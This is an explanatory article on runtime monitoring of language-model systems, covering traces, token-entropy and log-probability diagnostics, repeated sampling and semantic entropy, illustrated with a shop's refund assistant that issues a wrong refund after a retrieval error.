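# Runtime monitoring of language-model calls, retrieval pipelines and agents with internal diagnostics

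## What is a runtime diagnostic, and where does it sit in a deployed system?

Runtime monitoring means watching a software system while it serves real users, so that its operators notice faults early enough to act on them. A language model, an AI program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, can fail in ways that ordinary software rarely does. It can produce a well-written answer that is false, or work for hours on a task it will never finish. A runtime diagnostic is a single number, computed while such a system runs, that should indicate whether it is working properly. A monitor is the component that computes diagnostics, compares them with thresholds and raises alarms.

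### One call, then documents, then tools

For example, a shop might use a language model to handle refunds. A customer who bought headphones 40 days ago asks for a refund. The shop accepts returns within 30 days for electronics and 60 days for clothing, so the model should refuse.

The simplest way to use the model is a single call, which takes in text and returns text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model processes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation. The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by probability, then adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

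Suppose the reply so far reads "Your order is", and the model gives 0.90 to "eligible", 0.07 to "not" and 0.03 to everything else. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are about −0.11 for "eligible" and −2.66 for "not". The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, which computers handle better. Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. These measures describe the model's prediction of the next token, not whether headphones qualify for a refund after 40 days.

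The model's training data probably did not include the shop's current policy, so the shop adds a retrieval pipeline (also called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A search component scores each of the shop's stored documents for relevance to the customer's question and puts the best few into the model's input. The model then uses those documents to answer.

An agent also takes actions. The shop's program gives the model tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a payment. When the model outputs a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A step is one model action and its result, and a refund might take four steps. The whole sequence of steps in one run is a trajectory.

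### Why the dashboard stays green

The process goes wrong if the search component ranks the clothing policy slightly above the electronics policy. The model's input then has "60 days" at the top, the model replies with a polite confirmation, and the payment tool sends the money. Every request returns a success code, the process takes two seconds, and no server goes down.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, use the term silent failures for such cases, where the system stays available and its responses are technically valid but their relevance or safety gets worse. A team that had run agents in production for months described the same problem in August 2026, writing for the CNCF (the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects). Its agents looped, used up tokens and produced plausible but subtly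 wrong output rather than crashing with error reports, and the team could not tell from standard dashboards why an agent kept calling the same tool.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to operate agents, argues that software which looks for abnormal patterns in logs is inadequate for failures such as a badly conceived plan. It also distinguishes finishing a task from succeeding at it. For example, a coding agent's build can run to the end and leave a program full of bugs.

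The old measurements are still useful. The CNCF team recommends an alert whenever a session costs some multiple of that agent's rolling average, because in its experience a sudden jump in cost almost always meant a bug. The rolling average is a rough stand-in for a healthy baseline, which is the distribution of a diagnostic over runs known to be good. But a cost alert would miss the wrong refund, because a session that issues it costs the same as one that issues the right refund.

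Testing before launch can sometimes catch an error like the shop's. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) built a release gate for ticket-handling systems that runs each candidate version on a fixed set of tickets and blocks it if its scores fall too far. When Maiorano removed key safety constraints, the share of tickets that passed the policy checks fell by 97 percentage points on customer-support tickets and 93 on IT tickets, and the gate rejected the change. This is good evidence that a gate catches damage a team does to its own prompt, at least when the damage is this severe.

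A release test has known right answers and plenty of time. At runtime the request is new, nobody has labelled the answer, and the diagnostic may have to give a verdict before the payment goes out. The system can also change after the test. If someone adds the clothing page to the document store a week after launch, the release test can't catch the errors it causes. Change over time in the inputs, the documents, the model or its behaviour is called drift.

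### The four parts of a monitor

Any monitor, from a cost alert to a classifier on hidden activations, consists of a raw signal, a diagnostic, a decision rule and an action. The headphone request passes through them like this (the numbers are invented):

1. **Raw signal.** The search component returns three documents with relevance scores: clothing returns 0.62, electronics returns 0.60, shipping times 0.31.
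2. **Diagnostic.** The monitor subtracts the runner-up's score from the leader's and gets 0.02. A small gap means that the search barely separated the two policies.
3. **Decision rule.** The shop has set a threshold of 0.05, and a smaller gap raises an alarm.
4. **Action.** The program holds the payment and passes the case to an employee, who reads both policies and declines the refund. Passing a flagged case to a person or a stronger model is known as escalation.

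Each part can fail separately. If the document store has no electronics policy, the clothing page leads the shipping page by 0.31, so no alarm sounds and the customer gets the same wrong refund. The gap between scores does not reveal that a document is missing. A threshold can also be a guess, which the shop can avoid by choosing it on a calibration set, a collection of labelled past cases. Finally, an alarm does little good if the employee approves everything that arrives. Naveed and colleagues found that existing tools largely automate observation and detection, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

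The shop could compute other diagnostics for the same request, such as the log-probability of "eligible", the number of disagreements among five answers from the model, or the number of identical tool calls in a row.

### What the operator can see

Which diagnostics the shop can compute depends on how it gets its model. There are three levels of access.

With text-only access, the operator sends text to a company's interface and gets back text, plus some bookkeeping data such as token counts. The operator can repeat the question and compare the answers, ask the model how confident it is, or give the answer to a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. All of these checks require extra calls or tokens. Retrieval scores and tool results are also available if the search and the tools are the operator's own software.

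With log-probability access, the response also includes the log-probability of each output token. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, defines a `logprobs` setting that returns these values. *Log Probabilities*, from the hosting company DeepInfra, also describes an option to return between 1 and 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Entropy computed from these alternatives is approximate because they cover only part of the vocabulary. The model already calculates these probabilities to generate its output, so no second call is necessary.

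Full-weight access means the operator has the model's parameters and runs the model on machines it controls, as anyone with suitable hardware can do with an open-weight model. The operator can then see the full probability distribution and the hidden activations. Training a probe, a small classifier that computes a score from the activations, requires this level of access.

The middle level, access to log-probabilities, is less widely available than much of the research suggests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities. Access has been shrinking among the big closed providers. Anthropic has never returned them, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept the setting only with reasoning effort at "none", so developers have to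 choose between the model's reasoning and its log-probabilities. The O'Reilly article slightly overstates this restriction by saying that OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for its GPT-5 models. Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explained how to request up to 20 alternatives per token. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why the numbers had disappeared, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

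Providers restrict access to log-probabilities because they make it easier for a competitor to train a cheap imitation of the model, a process known as distillation. The O'Reilly essay acknowledges this but still calls the restriction a policy choice, since open-weight models expose everything at almost no cost. A business that rents a closed model, such as the shop, cannot use a diagnostic that needs activations, however well it works.

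### Traces and spans

A monitor can only use what the system records. The usual record is a trace, which covers everything the system did to answer one request. A trace consists of one span for each operation, and each span has a name, a start and end time, and a set of labelled values. Spans can be nested, so a tool call appears inside the agent run that triggered it.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, has a vocabulary for generative AI. With field names from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and invented values, the refund might leave this trace:

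```
invoke_agent     gen_ai.agent.name = "refund-assistant"
  retrieval      gen_ai.retrieval.documents =
                   [{"id": "returns-clothing", "score": 0.62},
                    {"id": "returns-electronics", "score": 0.60}]
  chat           gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1840
                 gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 35
  execute_tool   gen_ai.tool.name = "issue_refund"
                 gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"amount": 80}
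  chat           gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The gap diagnostic needs only the retrieval line. The list has a field for a judge model's grade, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, but none for token log-probabilities, so a team that wants to keep them has to define its own field.

The vocabulary for tracing LLM calls is still changing. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) noted in December that OpenTelemetry's conventions are now in their own repository, where everything still has the status "Development" and names can change. Adoption has already begun. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform as a public beta.

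Two details in Holloran's account affect diagnostics built on these records. First, instrumentation leaves out prompts, outputs and tool arguments by default, because they often contain personal data and can be very large. The trace above would then lack the line with the amount, and a judge model working from it would have no text to grade. Second, OpenAI includes tokens served from a cache in its input token count, while Anthropic leaves them out. For a 10,000-token prompt with 9,000 tokens cached, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. Under the OpenTelemetry convention, the count should include cached tokens. A team that records the raw figures instead would see this count rise or fall tenfold when it switches provider, even though nothing is wrong.

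Engineers tend to compute a few aggregate metrics from the traces, such as each tool's failure rate, and set alerts on them. The CNCF team's rule is to alert on such metrics and debug with traces.

### Five layers, and thin evidence

A trace of the refund covers the middle of the shop's system. A November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues has a wider scope. It is "multivocal", meaning that it draws on blogs, tool documentation and industry reports (57 sources) as well as academic papers (37). Naveed and colleagues sort what practitioners monitor into five layers.

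| Layer | What it contains | A question for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Data before it reaches the model | Is the stored policy complete and up to date? |
| Inference | The path from prepared input to model output, including retrieval | Did the search find the right policy, and does the answer follow from it? |
| Agentic | Planning, memory, tool use | Did the agent call the payment tool with valid arguments, and only once? |
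| Serving infrastructure | Computing, network, storage | Are the servers up and fast enough? |
| Application and business | The workflow that uses the output | How much money went to customers who were not due it? |

A fault in one layer can cause problems in others. For example, an outdated policy in preprocessing causes a wrong answer at inference and a financial loss in the accounts, and someone who monitors only the accounts will struggle to find the cause. None of the 94 sources covers the whole system.

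Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. For generative AI, the evidence comes mostly from vendors and other non-academic sources. Most figures for how well a diagnostic works therefore describe its performance on a benchmark and depend on that benchmark's mix of easy and hard cases.

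### Measuring a diagnostic

Those figures come in a few standard forms. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 requests, 950 of them correctly and 50 wrongly.

The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. If it flags 95 of the 950 good cases, the rate is 10%. The detection rate, which papers also call recall or power, is the share of bad cases that it flags. If it flags 40 of the 50 bad cases, the rate is 80%. At these rates, the employee who handles the alarms receives 135 of them, and fewer than a third are real, because good cases are much more common than bad ones.

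Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often want a measure that doesn't, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

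A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so about 80 of every 100 answers scored 0.8 are right. A score can be calibrated without having a high AUROC, and vice versa. If every correct answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, the AUROC is perfect, but anyone who reads 0.97 as a probability will pay every wrong refund. A monitor that gives all 1,000 requests a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated for this shop, because 95% of the answers are right, but its scores don't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

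## What do token probabilities reveal about a single answer?

The scores that take the least extra computation use the probabilities the model produced while writing the answer. The model produces one list of probabilities per token, so a monitor has to combine 300 lists into a single number for a 300-token answer. Researchers have several methods for this, and a poor choice can make a useful signal worthless.

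### From lists of probabilities to one number

Token entropy uses the whole list at one position. Multiply each token's probability p by its logarithm, add up the products and flip the sign:

H = −Σ p log p

If only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy using natural logarithms is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.15 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a threshold copied from a paper into code may need converting.

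An interface usually returns the top 20 tokens at most, so part of this sum is missing. Researchers commonly sum over the top k tokens and ignore the rest. With k = 2 in the first example, this omits the third token's contribution of 0.23, and the result is 0.57 instead of 0.80. Other researchers first rescale the top k probabilities to add up to one, which gives 0.53.

The operator can always calculate the missing probability by subtracting the sum of the returned probabilities from one. Even a small amount could matter in principle. For example, 1% of the probability spread evenly over 100,000 tokens would add 0.16 nats of entropy, more than the total in the confident example above.

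Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary seems harmless in practice. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, recomputed their scores for one model from the full vocabulary, and the AUROC typically changed by about 0.002. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, varied the number of alternatives from 5 to 20 and found that the entropy gap between right and wrong answers stayed about the same. But the average entropy of correct answers rose from 0.69 to 0.88 bits as the number of alternatives grew, so a threshold chosen with 5 alternatives is wrong for 20.

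Unlike entropy, negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on which token the software picked, because it is minus the log-probability of that token. In the refund reply, the NLL is 0.11 if the software draws "eligible" and 2.66 if it draws "not", while the entropy at that position is the same either way. The two measures agree on average, because entropy is the expected NLL before the draw.

Scoring a whole answer requires combining the probabilities of its tokens. For example, the tokens in the reply "Your order is eligible" might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90.

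| Diagnostic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Summed NLL | 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.11 | 1.07 |
| Mean NLL | 1.07 ÷ 4 | 0.27 |
| Worst-token NLL | the largest of the four | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | e to the power of the mean NLL | 1.31 |

The summed NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply, which is 0.34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each position. Perplexity always ranks answers in the same order as mean NLL, so the two have identical AUROCs. Listing them as separate methods in a paper counts the same method twice.

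"Your" has the lowest probability of any token in this reply because the model might have opened with "Good news" or "Thanks" instead. That low probability is unrelated to whether the customer should get the money.

### Which number separates right answers from wrong ones?

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested all these scores on open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. The models answered questions from mathematics and science benchmarks, writing out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each final answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. A manual check of 1,000 marks agreed with 99% of them.

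Their tables give AUROCs for eight models on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). The AUROCs vary widely across these 24 combinations.

| Diagnostic | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Summed entropy | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Summed NLL | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Mean entropy | 0.53 | 0.88 |
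| Mean NLL or perplexity | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Worst-token NLL | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Summed entropy was the best single measure in 16 of the 24 combinations. In some of the others, the best was a low percentile of the token entropies, which reflects uncertainty at the model's most confident tokens.

Results for one model are a poor guide to results for others in the same family. On MATH, summed entropy reached 0.93 for Qwen3 4B but only 0.60 for the larger Qwen3 8B, for which no other score exceeded 0.65.

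### Why sums beat averages

For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH, summed NLL had an AUROC of 0.91 and mean NLL had an AUROC of 0.41. An AUROC below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to look more confident per token than right ones. This is the most extreme case, but the sum beat the mean in all 24 combinations, for both entropy and NLL.

The summed NLL is the mean NLL multiplied by the number of tokens. So when the sum separates right answers from wrong ones and the mean doesn't, much of the information must come from length. Suppose a right solution has 200 tokens and a mean NLL of 0.20, for a sum of 40, and a wrong one has 900 tokens and a mean of 0.15, for a sum of 135. A model that is failing to solve a problem tends to try again and restate things, and restated numbers are very easy to predict, so they lower the mean while the sum keeps growing.

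Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, also noticed that correct reasoning often reached a confident answer early, while incorrect reasoning ran on unproductively. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's STEM experiment may exaggerate this pattern because they capped responses at 2,048 tokens. A response that hits the cap before reaching an answer is both very long and wrong.

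Length can also distort the experiment itself. Computing an AUROC requires marking each answer right or wrong, and researchers often automate this by measuring word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the reply scores 0.29 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure. Several papers use a cut-off of 0.5, which would mark this correct reply wrong. The reply also has a higher summed NLL than a one-word reply would, because each extra token adds to the sum, so the diagnostic is credited with detecting an error when the answer was correct.

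Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that any bias shared by the diagnostic and the marking skews the AUROC. Random marking errors matter less because they only pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5. They then compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of marking, using four models and four question-answering datasets. Response length alone was competitive with the real diagnostics under many of the overlap-based markings, but it came last under marking by judge models, which agreed best with human annotators.

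This objection mostly doesn't apply to the STEM results, because only the final answer was marked there. But for GPT-OSS 20B, long answers almost certainly were wrong more often, so counting tokens might have worked nearly as well. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not test length alone on the STEM benchmarks. Mean entropy, which divides length out, still reached 0.77 for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH, which suggests that length doesn't explain the whole result.

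An operator can count tokens with text-only access, so measuring length doesn't require log-probabilities. A length signal is also easily distorted. If the shop tells its assistant to write longer replies, every sum goes up, even though the error rate may not change.

### Estimating accuracy for a slice of traffic

Entropy Sentinel, the system that gives Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's paper its name, has a more modest goal than judging each answer. It estimates what share of answers are right in a slice of traffic, such as all of last week's questions about returns. It works as follows:

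1. At every token, the software computes entropy from the top 20 log-probabilities.
2. It summarises the answer in 17 numbers, called an entropy profile. These include the mean, maximum and sum of the entropies, five percentiles, measures of spread and shape, and the NLL scores.
3. A small classifier, trained on answers that someone has already marked, turns the profile into an estimated probability that the answer is right.
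4. The software averages these probabilities over the slice.

In the main test, the classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, and its inputs were ten of the 17 numbers. It trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, the easy and hard ends of the range of difficulty, and then estimated each model's accuracy on eight other benchmarks.

The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. The Pearson correlation between estimated and true accuracy, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line, was between 0.83 and 0.99 for the nine models. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty raised the errors to between 9 and 19 points, but the correlations stayed between 0.84 and 0.99. The ranking of slices from worst to best is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, since an estimator that is 15 points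 too high everywhere still has a perfect correlation.

The choice of labelled examples mattered most. The classifier had a median error of 26 points when trained on two hard benchmarks, GPQA and LiveMathBench, compared with 9 when trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. A classifier that has seen few successes does badly on easy questions. For the shop, this means labelling plenty of routine refunds as well as disputed ones.

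The type of classifier made little difference, and the team may not need one. An older method called ATC takes a single score and picks the threshold at which the share of labelled answers on the confident side equals the share that are correct. It then estimates accuracy on new traffic as the share of answers on the confident side of that threshold. Using only the highest entropy in each answer, ATC had a median error of 8 points over all the training sets, while the random forest had 13.

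Per-answer AUROC explained less than 10% of the variation in slice error, so a classifier could estimate accuracy well for a slice while judging individual answers poorly. For example, if it gives 0.7 to each of 200 answers and 140 are right, its estimate for the slice is exactly right, but the scores don't help find the 60 wrong answers. A shop could use such a system to decide which kind of question needs work, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to hold a particular payment.

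Refund conversations look more like chat than like olympiad problems, and the evidence for chat is less consistent. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had a judge model, GPT-5.4-Mini, grade replies to 1,300 turns of real user conversation in 11 categories. They trained on ten categories, predicted the average grade in the eleventh, and repeated this for each category. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated with the judge's grades at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Ministral-3 3B had the lowest correlation, −0.22, despite scoring 0.98 on the STEM benchmarks.

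They did test length alone on chat, where it reached a correlation of 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and no more than 0.40 for any other model. Adding length to the entropy profile changed the four good results by 0.01 at most, which is fairly strong evidence that the chat signal isn't just a proxy for length. The test doesn't show whether the STEM sums mainly reflect length, though, because the sums contributed little on chat for some models. For Phi-3.5-Mini, for example, summed entropy correlated with the grades at 0.14 and mean entropy at 0.91.

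That 0.91 is positive, so categories in which the model was less certain got better grades, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. This could be real, since good creative writing allows many more possible next words than good code does. However, average token probability also has a positive sign in the same table, though it should move in the opposite direction to entropy, so the signs may be unreliable. Either way, a team should check the direction in its own data before assuming that high entropy is bad.

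The classifier should also be retrained whenever the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens) or the prompt format changes, because either change shifts the entropies even if the model is as capable as before.

### Stopping once the model is sure

Operators can also use entropy to limit how long a model works. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and operators pay for every token. If low entropy means the model has already reached the right answer, software can stop the working early.

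Sharma and Chopra tested an entropy-based stopping rule on GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-30B. Each model could work on a problem for up to four rounds of 8,192 tokens. If the mean entropy after the first round is at or below a threshold, the program returns the answer. Otherwise, the model continues with the remaining rounds. The threshold is the mean entropy of correct answers in a labelled sample, for which the paper recommends 5 to 10 examples.

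The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Sharma and Chopra report savings of 26.7% to 50.5% across the nine pairings of model and test, with no loss of accuracy. The models got 88% to 100% of the low-entropy questions right. Right and wrong answers differed in entropy by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.68 to 0.92 if the entropies follow bell curves.

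The reported token savings may be overstated. All the AIME figures are multiples of 1/30 (26.7% is 8/30 and 43.3% is 13/30), as would be expected if the paper counted the share of questions that stopped early. Those questions still use tokens in their first round, so if the rounds are equally long, stopping 43.3% of the questions early saves about 32% of the tokens.

The accuracy figures are also less reliable than they appear. Sharma and Chopra say they graded the low-entropy questions on the answer after all four rounds, but a system that stops early would return the answer from the first. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The main table lists a saving of 43.3% for Qwen3-30B on AIME 2024 and no loss for GPT-OSS 20B, while a second table lists a saving of 24% and a loss of two points.

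Other methods measure confidence in the answer instead of averaging over the working.

- *EAT* (2025) periodically inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token. Once that entropy stops fluctuating, the software ends the reasoning. This used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without harming accuracy.
- Laaouach's *HALT-CoT* (2025) stops when the entropy of the answer is low. It saved 15% to 30% on three easier benchmarks, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full-length result.
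- Razaviyayn and Feizi follow how confidence in the intermediate answers changes over time, and report 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning.

The percentages come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But four teams found savings with different stopping rules, which makes it likely that reasoning models often keep reasoning for some time after reaching their answer.

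The method failed on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Its mean entropy on GPQA Diamond was 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones, a difference well within chance. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the signal emerges from advanced training. One model is weak evidence for this, and the choice of diagnostic may partly explain the failure. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tables, mean entropy is also close to useless for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of 0.56 on MATH and 0.53 on OlympiadBench. Summed entropy reaches 0.89 and 0.86 on the same benchmarks.

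### Confident mistakes and uncertain wording

An early-stopping rule uses the least computation on confident answers, including wrong ones, and no entropy threshold can separate the confident wrong answers from the confident right ones. In the refund case, a model that carefully reads the clothing policy at the top of its input should put nearly all its probability on "eligible". The entropy is then close to zero, as it would be if the customer were owed the refund.

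Token probabilities can also overstate uncertainty when several wordings mean the same thing. Suppose a refund is plainly due and the model assigns a third of the probability to each of "Yes", "Sure" and "Certainly". The entropy is 1.10 nats, which looks like serious doubt, although all three words lead to the same decision. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* for computing uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens, which usually requires sampling several answers.

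A partial remedy needs only one call. The shop can ask the model for a single label, "refund" or "refuse", and read the probability of that label. The choice of wording then no longer affects the probability, but the model can still be confidently wrong. One developer who tried this reported in a January 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the log-probabilities arrived normally until they switched on structured outputs, a feature that forces replies into a fixed format. After that, the list came back empty.

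### Who can still get log-probabilities?

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose log-probabilities partly because "most model-serving APIs" expose them. Software for running open-weight models does, but the APIs for the strongest commercial models no longer do.

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, still requires a reasoning effort of "none" for log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they never return log-probabilities. Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, but the Chinese edition of its instructions, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the `logprobs` field as ignored. A program that requests log-probabilities therefore gets a normal reply without them, and its developer may not notice. According to the forum reply, Google's Gemini 3.X models have also stopped returning them.

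| Models | Log-probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Open-weight models on the operator's own machines | Yes, for the full vocabulary |
| Open-weight models from a hosting company | Depends on the host; DeepInfra offers up to 20 alternatives per token |

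Entropy Sentinel's results come from models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, which an operator can run on one large graphics card. A business that rents the most capable closed models can't compute the same diagnostics, and only the providers can check whether they would work on those models.

If a closed model doesn't provide token probabilities, a small local model can read its text and compute the entropy itself. *EAT* used a 4-billion-parameter local model to decide when Claude 3.7 should stop reasoning, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one to do the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This only works if the reasoning arrives as readable text. OpenAI's interface has an option to return the reasoning tokens, but they are encrypted, so a local model can't read them.

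## What do repeated samples and stated confidence add?

A business that uses a closed model can still ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence, because both checks need only text.

### Asking the same question five times

Software usually draws tokens at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. In 2023, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used this in a method called self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one. They designed it to improve accuracy, but the share of answers that agree also works as a diagnostic. If four of five replies to the headphone request approve the refund, agreement is 80%.

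In *When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper at the ACL computational linguistics conference, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested how well disagreement between repeated answers predicts errors. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times. A program then extracted the final answers and computed the entropy of their distribution, which they call answer instability. It is zero when all five answers match and 1.61 nats when all five differ.

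The five answers matched in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. When the five answers didn't all match, the majority answer was wrong 62% of the time. A monitor that raised an alarm at any disagreement would therefore have detected 60% of the wrong majority answers and falsely flagged 9% of the correct ones.

The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made too few errors for a precise estimate, to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.68 on maths, 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.96 on instructions with a rule that a program could check. The 0.96 is less useful than it looks because the "answer" in those tasks was the program's verdict, and anyone with such a program can check the first reply directly without generating the other four.

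Arana and colleagues also tried two uses for the signal. A system that answers only when all five samples agree would answer 81% of the prompts and get 90.5% of them right, compared with about 81% if it answered everything. They found the same result for every entropy threshold from 0 to 0.5 and concluded that the threshold needs little tuning. But the lowest nonzero entropy that five samples can produce is just over 0.5, for a four-to-one split, so every threshold in that range accepts only unanimous answers.

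The other use was repair, in which the system asks again after a disagreement and tells the model to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Repairing every answer raised it to 100%, but repairing only after disagreements used 22% fewer tokens. These gains are hard to believe, because 92.3% is 480 out of 520, the result if repair corrected all 61 unstable errors and made no right answers wrong. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction itself, which the original prompts didn't include.

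### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Matching final answers works for numbers and option letters, but two chat replies can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it as a way to detect false answers in *Nature* in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only text:

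1. **Sample.** The shop's program asks the model about the headphones ten times.
2. **Group by meaning.** Another model checks whether two replies entail each other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true too. "You will get a full refund" entails "You will get some money back", but not the reverse, so these two go into different groups.
3. **Compute the entropy over the groups.** Suppose six replies approve a refund, three refuse and one offers store credit. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

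The maximum for ten replies is 2.30 nats, when each has its own meaning. Ten approvals in ten different wordings would score zero.

### How semantic entropy does in newer tests

Semantic entropy often does worse than simpler scores. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, using four open-weight models and five extra samples per question. Their average AUROCs on question answering include these:

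| Diagnostic | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether samples support or contradict the answer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on maths. Li and colleagues weighted the samples by their log-probabilities, so their version had more information than the text-only one. However, five samples may be too few for semantic entropy, and all four models are small.

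Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY got similar results with a larger model. Their paper, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), reports AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, mostly with ten samples per question. The AUROCs were low mainly because the samples often agreed. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell in one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, which makes the entropy zero.

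Some of this came from how Pawar and colleagues formed the groups. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped replies whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than testing entailment. One misread digit on a cheque changes the amount but barely changes the embedding, so the grouping hid real disagreement. When they used the degree of similarity directly, without groups, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques and from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries. But the same score reached only 0.47 on financial summaries written by GPT-4.1-mini, so anyone using it would need to test it on their own model.

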